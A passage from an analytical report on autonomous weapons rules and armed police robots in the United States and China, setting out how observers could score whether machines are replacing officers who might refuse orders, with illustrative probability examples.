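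A memo of principles ranks a little higher. In 2021 the Pentagon issued six tenets for developing AI responsibly, and in October 2026 GAO published a review of ten AI projects. The review's director noted that the tenets came in a memo, not a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on four of the ten projects told GAO that their requirements didn't match the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts, and staffing can show how seriously a state takes its own rules.

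Doctrine carries more weight than a memo because officers train by it, although American commanders may depart from it in exceptional circumstances. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without telling the public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and future ones as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the future systems, an action would go ahead if the supervisor did nothing. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements could be true, since the passage is in a chapter about the future. The newest edition available to the public dates from 2018, so an outsider reading it would miss the change.

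A regulation binds a department's staff, and a statute also binds the department's head. This ranking of documents works only where officials follow the written rules. If a ruler ignores the courts, a sergeant's training manual is better evidence of what the police will do than the constitution.

### Directive 3000.09

The best-known binding text on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before entering service. At the second review, the officials check that training and doctrine exist, that lawyers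 have examined the weapon, and that trained operators have clear procedures for switching off its functions. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

None of this requires a person to approve each shot. A commander who chooses the place and time, then lets the weapon select its own targets, may have exercised enough judgement to comply.

The directive covers non-lethal as well as lethal force, so it would apply to an army robot that chose whom to tear-gas in an American city. But it binds only organisations within the Department of Defense, not the Border Patrol, federal prisons or city police, which do most of the coercive work in the United States. The Posse Comitatus Act generally keeps federal soldiers out of policing, though the Insurrection Act lets a president make exceptions.

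The directive also exempts unarmed machines. It would not require approval for a robot that only blocked a road or, on a common reading, for software that told officers whom to seize. CSIS wants the definition to include software that selects targets and directs weapons, arguing that the decision to kill is increasingly made there. A House Armed Services Committee defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

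On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026)). The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared that summer. Annual reviews of the directive would let observers compare each version with the last, but would reveal less about practice, because the Pentagon won't discuss reviews of particular weapons, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found.

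### Police rules that assume a human officer

International rules on police use of force assume that the officer is a person. In 1990 a UN congress in Havana adopted the *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials*. Under these principles, officers are to identify themselves and give a clear warning before shooting, and may kill deliberately only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

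Under the principles, governments also should not punish an officer who, in keeping with them, refuses an order to use force. An officer who obeys an order he knows to be manifestly unlawful can't use the order as a defence if he had a reasonable chance to refuse. Machines weaken both rules, because the first protects nobody if no officer receives the order, and the second can apply only to operators and commanders.

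The principles are not a treaty, so national law matters more. China's police law requires officers to carry out orders they think are mistaken, but lets them refuse orders that go beyond the legal duties of the police. Perhaps few officers have ever used this right. Still, if a legislature dropped such a clause, or replaced "officer" with "authorised system" in the rules on who may use force, it would be preparing for machines in a law that binds the whole force.

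A treaty on autonomous weapons is at least two years away. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva in November 2026. On 21 November they agreed that a group of government experts should develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether to make it binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had voted in October in favor of negotiating an instrument. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026).

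Even a strong agreement in 2028 might not cover weapons used by riot police. The convention applies to armed conflict, and its amended first article excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Negotiators can give a new protocol a wider scope, so an observer should check whether they do. If they don't, a state could accept a complete ban on autonomous weapons in war and still use them on its own citizens.

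### Which numbers to collect

| Number | Why it matters | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised posts and actual staff | The gap between them is the number of vacancies | Budgets, staffing decrees, ministers' speeches, audits |
| Share of conscripts | They soon return to civilian life, and may be readier to refuse | Call-up decrees, defence yearbooks |
| Operators and line officers | Their ratio shows whether fewer people need to obey | Job advertisements, training courses |
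| Recruits from distant regions | They have fewer ties to the crowd | Job advertisements, local news, obituaries |

Open states publish much of their force structure data. Britain's Home Office reports police numbers for England and Wales twice a year, and Eurostat collects totals for EU countries. For closed states, the usual starting point is *The Military Balance*, a yearbook from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS).

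A rise in drone operators doesn't always mean that fewer people have to obey. CSIS estimates that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small attack drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander. If a riot squad of 100 became such a drone unit, it would still have 100 people who could refuse, though they would be farther from the crowd.

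New career fields are good evidence that a force expects to keep its machines, because officers' promotions then depend on them. The Pentagon wants its planned Autonomous Warfare Command working by 1 October 2027, and its plan set a deadline of 4 December 2026 for directing the services on careers in robotics (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The US Army has separately ordered the creation of autonomous formations in branches from armour to supply (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). These plans are strong evidence of reliance on machines in war, but they would bear on control of the American population only if the new units trained for crowd control or came under a domestic agency.

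### The People's Armed Police since 2018

China's leaders enlarged the People's Armed Police after the army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, partly so that they wouldn't need the army for such work again. The IISS estimated the force at about 660,000 people before its reorganisation in 2018 and about 500,000 afterwards. It shrank by nearly a quarter mainly because the border guards, the firefighters and the units that protected officials moved to civilian agencies, though the coast guard moved in. Automation had little to do with the fall, although someone looking only at the headcounts could mistake it for the cause.

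The change of command mattered more. Until 2018 the force answered to both the government and the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and local officials had some power to call it out. Since then it has answered to the commission alone, so fewer people can use it without Xi or withhold it from him. The reorganisation also created two mobile contingents that can deploy across provinces, making it easier to confront a crowd with troops from elsewhere. Both changes made the force more dependable for Xi without replacing any of its members.

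The People's Armed Police has reached the training stage with drones, at least for combat. Global Times' *Chinese People's Armed Police train with FPV drones* (2025) reports that a unit in Yunnan practised flying small attack drones through windows in spring 2025, after about two months on simulators. One drill took two operators to hit a single target, so it saved no labour. The unit also demonstrated software that locks on to a target and continues the attack under jamming, when an operator might be unable to call it off. None of the drills in the article involved a crowd.

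Staff cuts would be hard to spot. The IISS has kept its estimate at about 500,000 for years, which suggests it is carrying forward a rounded guess. A cut of 20,000 officers, enough to matter in Beijing, would probably not change the estimate.

### Shortage or replacement

Suppose two police forces each have 8,000 officers, down from 10,000, and have bought machines that do the work of 2,000. One still has 10,000 posts in its budget but can't fill them all. The other has abolished 2,000 posts. The first has a shortage of officers, while the second has replaced officers with machines.

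A state's efforts to fill enforcement posts help distinguish a real staff shortage from a plan to replace people with machines. A state with a real shortage raises pay, lowers its entry standards and keeps the empty posts in its budget, as New York did with its prison officers, while a state that is replacing people abolishes posts even though it still has applicants. Timing also helps, since vacancies come before the machines in a shortage and usually after them in a replacement.

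Low birth rates and better-paid private jobs affect recruitment in other public services, such as the fire brigade, as well as in the riot police. If the state hires plenty of firefighters while its riot squads shrink, these pressures are a poor explanation for the decline.

In November 2024 Russia's interior minister, Vladimir Kolokoltsev, put the number of police vacancies at about 174,000, or nearly 19 per cent. Yet presidential decrees had been raising the number of authorised posts, from about 922,000 in 2023 to about 938,000 in 2025, though some of the increase was probably for the annexed parts of Ukraine. Pay was low, and the army was offering recruits far more. Russia's riot police moved in 2016 to the National Guard, a separate force under Vladimir Putin's former chief bodyguard, so an observer trying to judge whether Russia has enough officers to face a crowd would need that force's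 vacancy figures.

Automation of enforcement in China will soon be hard to interpret as a warning sign. Annual births there fell by about half between 2016 and 2023, so the number of 18-year-olds will fall by about half between 2034 and 2041. Every Chinese force that recruits young people will then have a good reason to buy machines to make up for the shortage of recruits.

Machines make a ruler less dependent on his officers even if he only means them to cover vacancies. In the earlier illustration, a force of 10,000 that needed 6,000 to hold the capital would lose it if more than 40 per cent refused. With 2,000 vacancies and no machines, it would lose the capital if more than 25 per cent of the remaining officers refused. Once machines fill the gap, more than 50 per cent would have to refuse, so the ruler is safer than he was with a full force of people. His motive still helps to predict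 what he will do next. But temporary cover can become permanent replacement without anybody planning it, if the finance ministry abolishes posts that have been empty for years.

### Changes that would count strongly

A unit with operators and technicians but no line officers would be a strong warning sign if it had a task of its own, such as holding a district during a protest. Without such a task, it could be an ordinary support unit, like the drone teams that many police forces have. The unit's written duties therefore matter more than its equipment. A state that publishes neither may still reveal them in job advertisements.

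Removing an officer's right to abort would be an even stronger warning sign, because cost and safety seldom explain it. In the American directive, the clause to watch is the one requiring clear procedures for operators to switch functions off. A state can also keep such a rule but make people afraid to use it. According to ExecutiveGov, Hegseth's counter-drone memo requires anyone who rejects a request to give a signed explanation, which goes to a central task force. That is reasonable for equipment paperwork, but if a police force required the same of officers who stopped a riot robot, few would do so again.

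Exercises in which machines face a crowd with no human cordon behind them would show that commanders were ready to do without one. Du Bo's team has only imagined such an exercise. State television could stage one with a few dozen actors, so a single broadcast would be weak evidence. The same exercise in several cities, with the riot squads on other duties, would be much stronger evidence.

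## Armed police robots in democracies

Police in democracies own many of the same machines as police in closed states. Nearly 60 police forces in California use drones, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. Bloomberg counted more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (units for armed standoffs) with robot dogs, and HuffPost Greece reports that the municipal police in Athens now have one. Police use of robots is therefore not enough to show that a state is closing off opposition, though arming those robots might be. The best-documented disputes over armed police robots come from the United States, where police have seldom armed a robot and have usually met resistance when they tried.

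### Six American disputes

In 2015 Rick Becker, a North Dakota legislator, proposed banning all weapons on police drones and requiring police to get a warrant for drone surveillance. After a lobbyist for the state's police officers objected, legislators narrowed the ban to lethal weapons. Most states had no rule about weapons on police drones, so North Dakota's police were more restricted than most, although news reports called it the first state to legalise drones with stun guns and tear gas. There is no public record of a North Dakota force using an armed drone.

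On 7 July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and injured nine people, then held out in a college building. When negotiations failed, police fixed about half a kilogram of explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it towards him by remote control and detonated the explosive. He was the first person American police had killed with a robot. The department had no plan or policy for this, and officers improvised the weapon that night. In 2018 a grand jury declined to charge them. Any force with a bomb squad has the same parts, so purchase records wouldn't show which forces could use a robot this way.

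In February 2021, New York police sent an unarmed robot dog, leased from Boston Dynamics, to a home invasion in the Bronx, and a video of it caused an outcry. In March, two council members introduced a bill that would have barred the police from any "use, attempted use or threatened use of a robot armed with any weapon", according to Wood, in *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) presented the bill as a model for other cities. The police ended the lease early, in April, and the bill never passed. Mayor Eric Adams brought the robot dog back in 2023, still unarmed.

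Axon, which makes the Taser, announced in June 2022 that it would develop a drone with a stun gun to stop school shootings. A gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, nine days earlier. Axon's ethics board of outside experts had recently voted 8 to 4 against a smaller police trial of such drones. Nine of the 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The board could not block a product, so the strongest way its members could refuse was to resign publicly.

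The disputes in Oakland and San Francisco arose from a 2021 California law that requires police to list their military equipment and get public approval for using it. Oakland's police told members of a civilian oversight body that they wanted the option of firing live shotgun rounds from a robot. The Intercept reported this in October 2022, and the department then said it had dropped the idea, which never reached a vote.

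In San Francisco, a member of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, added a sentence to a draft police policy barring robots from using force against anybody. The police replaced it with one allowing robots to use deadly force when lives were in imminent danger and no other option was as good. On 29 November 2022, the supervisors voted 8 to 3 for an amended version that allowed robots with explosives in extreme situations with no alternative (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*). After protests, the supervisors unanimously banned the practice for the time being a week later, at the second vote that the city's rules require (The Robot Report).

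In Dallas, Oakland and San Francisco, police wanted lethal robots for standoffs with an armed person, not for crowds. A robot that can kill one barricaded gunman would not help a ruler whose riot police refuse to clear a square, so these cases have little to do with the enforcement roles that keep a ruler in office. The dispute over less-lethal weapons matters more because police use tear gas and rubber bullets on crowds.

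### Bills and laws up to the end of 2026

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wants a much broader ban than San Francisco's. In June 2026 EFF argued that a good law must cover both drones and ground robots and bar them from using pepper spray, rubber bullets and stun guns as well as deadly force. It also wants cities and states to stop buying weaponised machines. No measure that has taken effect does all of this.

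| Measure | Machines covered | Force ruled out for police | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota, 2015 | Drones | Lethal weapons | Law |
| San Francisco, 2022 | Ground robots | Deadly force | Temporary ban in city policy |
| Illinois, 2023 | Drones | All weapons | Law |
| California, AB 2681, 2024 | Both | All weapons | Governor's veto |
| Massachusetts, H 5444, 2026 | Both | All weapons, when aimed at people | Passed the House, then stopped in a Senate committee |
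| New York City, 2026 | Ground robots | All weapons, and any use likely to injure | Proposed |

Illinois, North Dakota and Virginia restrict weapons on police drones, so Guariglia (2026) is too sweeping in writing, in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, that no laws protect Americans from police who use armed drones and robots. The claim is much closer to the truth for ground robots.

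The Illinois law banned weapons, including gas, on police drones but let police fly the drones over public events, which they couldn't do before (Hollister, in *Illinois drone weapons facial recognition law*). Ohio's law, which the governor signed in 2026, requires a warrant for a drone search wherever an officer would need one in person, with several exceptions (McGowan, in *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions*).

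California's bill to prohibit weaponized drones deliberately made no exception for police, according to *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (Police Magazine, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that police sometimes use robots to drive armed suspects out of buildings with less-lethal force (Putman, *Calif. governor vetoes bill that would prohibit weaponized drones*). The sponsor tried again with *Weapons* (California Legislature, 2025), which failed in February 2026.

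The most developed text is the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026). Anyone who made, sold or operated an armed robot would face at least 18 months in prison. Police could use one only to deal with explosives, or to destroy property when somebody was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Dallas bomb would be illegal under these terms unless a court accepted that the police had meant to destroy property. Each force would have to send the state a quarterly report of every use, and the reports would be public records.

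The bill would also make it a crime for anyone, including police, to physically restrain a person with a robot. The ban would cover net-firing robot dogs like those Nexwise sells in China. This may be the bill's most valuable safeguard against irreversible rule, because seizing people is the part of riot control that still needs the most personnel. But the bill exempts the Massachusetts National Guard, which governors call out when the police can't cope. The ban therefore wouldn't apply to the Guard at the stage of a crisis when refusal to obey orders has most often decided the outcome.

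According to the Daily Hampshire Gazette, the Massachusetts House passed the bill 155 to 1 in May 2026, after similar bills in every session since 2017. The Senate's formal session ended on 31 July without a vote on it, and in September LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) still listed no action since 21 May.

Robot makers have supported such laws. Boston Dynamics testified in favour of the Senate's version, and in 2022 it and five other companies pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots (Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*). One of the five was the Chinese company Unitree. In 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers on exercise with a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like a Unitree model, so a maker's pledge may not stop buyers from arming its robots.

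Some bills would do little to restrict the state. In the New York State Assembly's *NYS Assemblyman Clyde Vanel and Senator Jeremy Cooney Introduce NYS Responsible Robotics*, the sponsors of the state's Responsible Robotics Act say it would create crimes for arming robots while allowing lifesaving uses by police. Such a bill would protect people from one another, but how much it protected them from the police would depend on how it defined "lifesaving."

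### What an observer can verify

The American disputes involved some combination of advance publication, a vote, courts, a free press and a human operator. No case had all five from the start. In Dallas, the public learned of the robot bomb after it exploded, and in Oakland, press coverage settled the dispute before anyone voted.

Publication is the easiest of these to check, but closed states publish too, as the Zhengzhou police did with their drone quotation. The more important tests are whether people can read about equipment in time to object and whether the list is complete. According to *UCLA Cops Stockpile Drones And Less-Lethal Munitions For 'Emergency Incidents'* (Hyde, 2026), the police at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) reported in October 2026 that they had 3,117 less-lethal munitions and had used none of their military equipment outside training in 2025. A professor's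 petition against their launchers gathered hundreds of signatures. But the police report classes the department's semi-automatic rifles as standard-issue weapons rather than military equipment, so even a legal duty to publish leaves the police some choice about what counts.

Observers abroad can also look for votes that the police lost, since assemblies in closed states vote too but rarely reject proposals. World Journal reports that Minneapolis's council rejected a contract for police drones from the American company Skydio after residents protested, and that campaigners in New Orleans stopped a policy that might have allowed armed drones. In Florida, the Pasco County sheriff is asking elected commissioners for $9 million for drones, and their chairman has publicly called the spending a waste of money (Tampa Bay 28's *Pasco sheriff seeks $9 million for countywide drone program*).

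Court records are most useful when a case changed what officials did. In California, the American Civil Liberties Union sued Sonoma County over hundreds of warrantless drone searches of homes and gardens. Under a 2026 settlement, the county must get a warrant or the resident's consent before inspecting a home by drone.

When officials abandon a plan to arm police robots because of a news story, as Oakland's police did, that is better evidence of a free press than an absence of such stories. If no newspaper has exposed a plan, the police may not have one, or the newspapers may be afraid to print it.

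The human operator is the hardest feature to verify and the least useful for telling states apart. China's AnBot and Fuxi also have operators, and a software update could remove the need for one without outsiders noticing, as it could with South Korea's sentry guns. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University, warns that distance makes force easier to use. If so, an operator does not protect people much.

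### After the headlines

On the mildest reading of these disputes, people often talk about arming police robots but nothing comes of it. Much of the record supports this reading. More than six years after Dallas, the ACLU of Florida still described it as the only time American police had used a robot to kill. One criminologist told Har and Lauer that companies often develop equipment that departments turn out not to want, such as face recognition for body cameras. New York's police policy still bans weapons on robots, and council member Jennifer Gutierrez now wants to make the ban law, though her bill leaves out drones (CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*).

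Not all of these refusals have lasted. New York's robot dog returned after two years. Four years after Axon's retreat, Campus Guardian Angel planned to test, in Georgia and Florida schools, drones that can crash into a gunman or spray him with irritant. Skydio supplies many American police forces, and its chief executive, Adam Bry, said in 2026 that the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones. Companies relaxed their limits on armed drones without any change of government. EFF concludes that whether police arm drones depends more on companies' principles than on law.

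San Francisco still bans its police from using robots to kill, but control over police machines has weakened in other ways. In March 2024 the city's voters approved Proposition E, which let police use drones more freely and try out surveillance technology before the supervisors had approved a policy for it. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen then gave the police $9.4 million to expand their drones and surveillance, so they had to ask the city for less money. Lipton and Hussain (2026) judged in *EFF to San Francisco Police* that by September 2026 drone use had outpaced the written policy and escaped existing oversight. They work for EFF, which campaigns against such programmes, but oversight has clearly weakened. In October the police commission declined to add a warrant requirement to the new policy.

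This seems to support a darker reading, in which police acquire a capability under safeguards and keep it after the safeguards end. In an older example, the US border agency had Predator drones meant for the border, and in 2020 it flew one over protests in Minneapolis.

Some police robots would be more useful than others to a future ruler who inherited them. A few bomb-disposal robots would be nearly worthless. Police drones are multiplying much faster, and forces often buy them to make up for a shortage of officers. Fernández reports in *Called 911?* that St. Louis started with two, flown from police station roofs, and that New York's fly themselves to some emergency calls. Pasco's undersheriff says that drones help the force "send fewer deputies". These drones only watch, however, and a University of California, Berkeley, study found that they shortened response times but found no evidence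 that they reduced the use of force.

A city with a large fleet of unarmed drones already has the trained pilots, launch sites and software, which take the longest to put in place, and could add tear gas canisters in weeks. The capability to worry about is therefore a large drone fleet with no legal ban on weapons, which an observer could spot long before anyone armed it. Illinois's ban would make arming the drones illegal, whereas a police department could change its own policy overnight.

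Police in Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on farmers in 2024, and they answered to an elected state government, so even armed drones over a crowd don't reliably mark a state that is closing off opposition. The disputes in this record are also a biased sample. They arose only where somebody found out and objected, so democracies where police armed machines quietly would be missing. How much a sign this common should change an observer's mind depends on how often it appears in states that are closing off opposition and in states that aren't.

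The order of events is a better guide than the machines themselves to whether a state controls its police. Police who propose a weapon, lose a vote and go without it are under control. If a government abolishes the body that could refuse the weapon and its police arm drones soon afterwards, nobody is left who can take the drones away.

Outside observers who only count police units and machines can wrongly conclude that robots have replaced officers. New York has disbanded its riot squad, according to the city announcement in Drudge Retort's *NYC Officially Disbands the NYPD Riot Squad*, and it has robot dogs and drones that fly themselves. But the city gave the squad's work to patrol officers trained in crowd management and to a team of 30 officers trained in de-escalation, and it banned tear gas at demonstrations.

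## Weighing the signs together

Buying police robots is a warning sign only if states that are closing off opposition do it more often than other states. Nobody has measured how often either group buys them, so the percentages in the worked examples below are invented for illustration.

### What one sign is worth

Suppose that in 10 of 200 states, or 5 per cent, the rulers are closing off every way of removing them from power. Police buy robots in 8 of those 10 states (80 per cent) and in 57 of the other 190 (30 per cent). Then only 8 of the 65 states where police buy robots, about 12 per cent, have rulers who are closing off every way of removing them.

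A stricter sign would be that a state has automated several enforcement roles, cut the staff who held them and left no outside body to review the machines.

| Sign | Appears in dangerous states | Appears in other states | Chance of danger if seen | Chance of danger if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police buy robots | 80% | 30% | 12% | 1.5% |
| Several roles automated, staff cut, no outside review | 50% | 5% | 34% | 2.7% |

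The stricter sign is stronger evidence even though it misses half of the dangerous states. An observer can get the same results by multiplying the starting odds, 1 to 19, by how many times as often the sign appears in dangerous states as in other states. The robots appear 2.7 times as often, which gives odds of 2.7 to 19, and the stricter sign appears 10 times as often, which gives 10 to 19.

Most of the difference comes from specificity, the share of states without the danger in which the sign is correctly absent. It is 70 per cent for the robots and 95 per cent for the stricter sign. Harmless states outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. Even if every dangerous state bought robots, a purchase would raise the chance of danger only to 15 per cent. If instead only 10 per cent of harmless states bought them, a purchase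 would raise it to 30 per cent.

There is some evidence that signs based on equipment have low specificity. Sania and colleagues expected the features that help AI systems serve authoritarian ends to differ sharply between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both, in different combinations. None of the six systems they studied was a riot robot, so this is only weak evidence about machines that use force.

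The probability of irreversible rule after a sign appears depends as much on the starting estimate as on the sign. The V-Dem project, which measures democracy worldwide, counts 92 autocracies and finds that 41 per cent of the world's people live in countries that are becoming more authoritarian, according to Kaire's *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026). Neither number is the share of states making their rule irreversible, because voters can still remove some governments that weaken democracy, as Polish voters did in 2023. An observer who put the probability at 20 per cent before seeing the stricter sign would raise it to 71 per cent, while one who started at 1 per cent would raise it to 9 per cent.

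### A scoring sheet

To judge several signs, an observer can fill in one row for each enforcement role, with three scores.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine control | Machines only watch or warn | An operator commands each use of force, one machine at a time | One operator does the work of many officers | Machines use force unless somebody stops them |
| Share of holding capacity that machines cover | Under 10% | 10% to a third | A third to two-thirds | More than two-thirds |
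| Who can still refuse | Many officers, and an outside body that has blocked the police before | Many officers or such a body, but not both | A few dozen operators or technicians | Nobody the ruler couldn't replace within days |

A third of holding capacity is a natural dividing line because, in the earlier threshold example, a ruler whose machines covered a third was safe if no more than half of his officers would ever refuse. For a veto role, such as a missile crew, the observer would instead use the share of posts in the chain that machines fill.

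The row also needs a grade for the evidence. Grade A means people have seen the machines used against a crowd or fugitives, and staffing records match. Grade B means official documents, such as tenders, laws or the duties of a new unit. Grade C covers press reports, company claims and staged demonstrations. Where nothing is known, the observer should record the range of possible scores instead of a zero. For the palace guard of a closed state, that may be 0 to 3.

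The score for the role is the lowest of the three, because a ruler escapes refusal only if all three conditions hold. East Germany's SM-70, the tripwire device on its border fence, would score 3 for machine control. But the border stayed closed after the state removed the devices, and 47,000 border troops remained, so the devices had probably done little of the work of holding it. The lowest score, and therefore the score for the role, is probably 0. Averaging the three scores would give 1.3 and rank that border above a force in which remote-controlled machines had taken over a fifth of the work.

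The rule for combining scores can make a large difference to an index's results. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, by Snell, Mohamed, Hung and colleagues, rates how well placed 27 countries are to resist a loss of democracy that AI makes worse. New Zealand ranks 10th by a simple average of its five scores but 19th by a geometric mean, which penalises a weak score more heavily. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) deducts 4 per cent from a country's score for one documented case of a government using AI in a way that poses unacceptable risks to human rights or democracy, and at most 10 per cent for four or more. A country with 80 points would therefore keep at least 72, however many cases were documented.

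An observer should not combine the roles into one total for the state. El-Hage, Jamal and Piaggio (2026) warn that indexes built from many indicators can be poor at capturing the moment when a democracy breaks down. A total could also hide one dangerous role among three harmless ones.

### Which combinations should raise alarm

Four combinations would justify alarm:

- Riot police score 2 or more, on evidence of grade A or B. The ruler could then clear a square without most of his officers.
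- Riot police and border guards both score 2 or more. People who can't win in the street can often still leave, and here they would lose both options.
- Riot police score 1 or more soon after the government has abolished the body that reviewed police weapons.
- Two separately run forces abolish posts after buying machines, although both have plenty of applicants.

Other findings should not raise alarm by themselves. Machines that only watch or warn leave the use of force to officers, however many a state buys, though a large drone fleet with no legal ban on weapons deserves regular checks. Guns that face a foreign army, faster nuclear launch systems and a robot for standoffs with a gunman all have good explanations unrelated to disobedient officers. Filling vacancies while the state is still recruiting is also a good explanation, but only until the machines cover about a third of the holding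 capacity. Beyond that, what the ruler could do matters more than his motive.

The sheet measures only how far machines have replaced people, so a low score isn't reassuring when a ruler's human forces already obey him, as Iran's did in January 2026.

### Two police forces

The Chinese profile combines facts from Hangzhou, Zhengzhou and Shanghai because no single Chinese city has published enough to fill in a row. The American profile uses New York alone. Both profiles cover only riot control.

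| | Chinese city police | New York police |
|---|---|---|
| Machine control | 0 for Hangzhou's traffic robots and Zhengzhou's camera drones; 3 if the force owns robot dogs that fire nets on their own | 0: the robot dog is unarmed and the drones only watch |
| Share of holding capacity | Probably 0: in June 2026 Shanghai was still ordering 624 shields and 890 forked poles | 0: patrol officers have taken over the riot squad's work |
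| Who can still refuse | 1: many officers, but no outside body known to have blocked a purchase | 0 or 1: many officers, and a city council and press that have objected with some success |
| Evidence | B for the tenders, C for the robots | B and C |
| Missing | Which of the 30 cities that bought robot dogs have nets; officer numbers; unpublished orders | Numbers of drones and of officers trained for crowds |

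The New York and Shanghai police both score 0, or probably 0, for the role. Just counting the signs would have made New York look worse, because it has disbanded its riot squad, while Shanghai's police were buying equipment for people to hold.

The main difference is who could stop a change. In New York, public anger helped remove the police's robot dog, though only for two years. No comparable episode is known from the three Chinese cities, though police there might have dropped plans after private objections that outsiders would not have seen.

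A ruler can also send forces beyond the city police, so a fuller judgement would need rows for the People's Armed Police in China and the National Guard in New York.

The two profiles also show how much the result depends on the starting chance. If an observer starts from 20 per cent for a one-party state and 2 per cent for a democracy, learning that the police have bought robots would raise these to 40 and 5 per cent. The purchase is equally strong evidence in both cases, so the results differ only because the starting chances do. If the observer chose 20 per cent because the state has no independent courts, treating the lack of outside review as a further sign would count the same fact twice.

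### Shared causes, secrecy and bluff

Counting one cause several times is an easy way to reach a false alarm. Suppose an observer finds robots in the riot police, the border force and the prisons, and each discovery is 2.7 times as likely in a dangerous state as in a safe one. If the three discoveries were independent, they would raise the chance that the state is dangerous from 5 per cent to about 50. But if one finance ministry bought all the robots because the country was running out of recruits, the second and third discoveries add almost nothing, and the chance rises only to about 12 per cent.

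Before counting a second sign, the observer should ask how likely it was in a harmless state that already showed the first. Suppose that among states whose police have bought robots, 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 75 per cent of the others also buy them for prisons. Prison robots would be only 1.2 times as likely in a dangerous state, so finding them would raise the chance that a state is dangerous from 12 to 14 per cent. A law removing an operator's right to stop a machine would raise the chance much more, because a shortage of recruits doesn't explain it.

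Secrecy weakens the method most where the danger is greatest. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* says that important developments will probably be secret or hard to pick out from noise. Suppose the stricter sign exists in half of the dangerous states, but observers can see it in only two-fifths of that half, while harmless states hide nothing. Seeing the sign then raises the chance that a state is dangerous from 5 per cent to 17 per cent, compared with 34 per cent if no state hid it. Not seeing it lowers the chance only to 4.2 per cent.

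Some indexes unintentionally reward secrecy. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) notes that governments may be less inclined to disclose unacceptable uses of AI, yet it can deduct points only for documented cases. Snell and colleagues use an indicator only where a country has data for it, so a government that stopped publishing bad figures could improve its score. Reporting a range for unknown scores avoids this problem.

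Bluffing can cause the opposite error, an overestimate. At a Moscow air show in 1955, the Soviet Union reportedly flew the same bombers past the spectators more than once, and American intelligence overestimated the bomber fleet for several years. A ruler could similarly parade a few dozen riot robots and claim to have thousands. In Tyson and Smith's model, opponents rebel less when they expect the regime to be strong, so even a false claim could deter protest, and observers who repeated it would make it more effective.

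A ruler who still depends on his generals has a reason to hide a large purchase of enforcement robots, since Svolik's argument implies that they might act against him before the robots arrive. Once the robots work, he has a reason to show them off. A parade is ambiguous evidence because it could be an inexpensive bluff, but real replacement leaves traces of further spending, such as operators' salaries, spare batteries and repeat orders. Staff cuts are the most convincing sign, because a ruler who knew that his robots were for show would be foolish to dismiss officers he still needed.

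### Published lists and forecasts

No published indicator list appears to score enforcement roles one by one. The closest thing to a country ranking is the index from Snell and colleagues, which has 29 indicators about AI and 88 about the general health of democracy. Scores run from 86.2 for Denmark to 28.6 for China. Its five drivers are economic inequality, the information environment, divisions within the elite, state capacity and polarisation. Snell and colleagues say they have yet to include AI in the executive branch, or AI that strengthens surveillance and loyalty screening. The index could help an observer choose a starting probability, but its scores would not change if a police force replaced its riot squads with machines.

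Longview Philanthropy, which funds work on catastrophic risks, lists developments to track: relations between governments and leading AI companies, the use of AI in critical government functions, and changes in the companies' internal policies. Tracking these would reveal a secret agreement to supply a government with AI long before any robots were deployed. The scoring sheet would detect machines that a state arms company had built without help from a leading AI company. The two lists cover different stages, so observers would benefit from using both.

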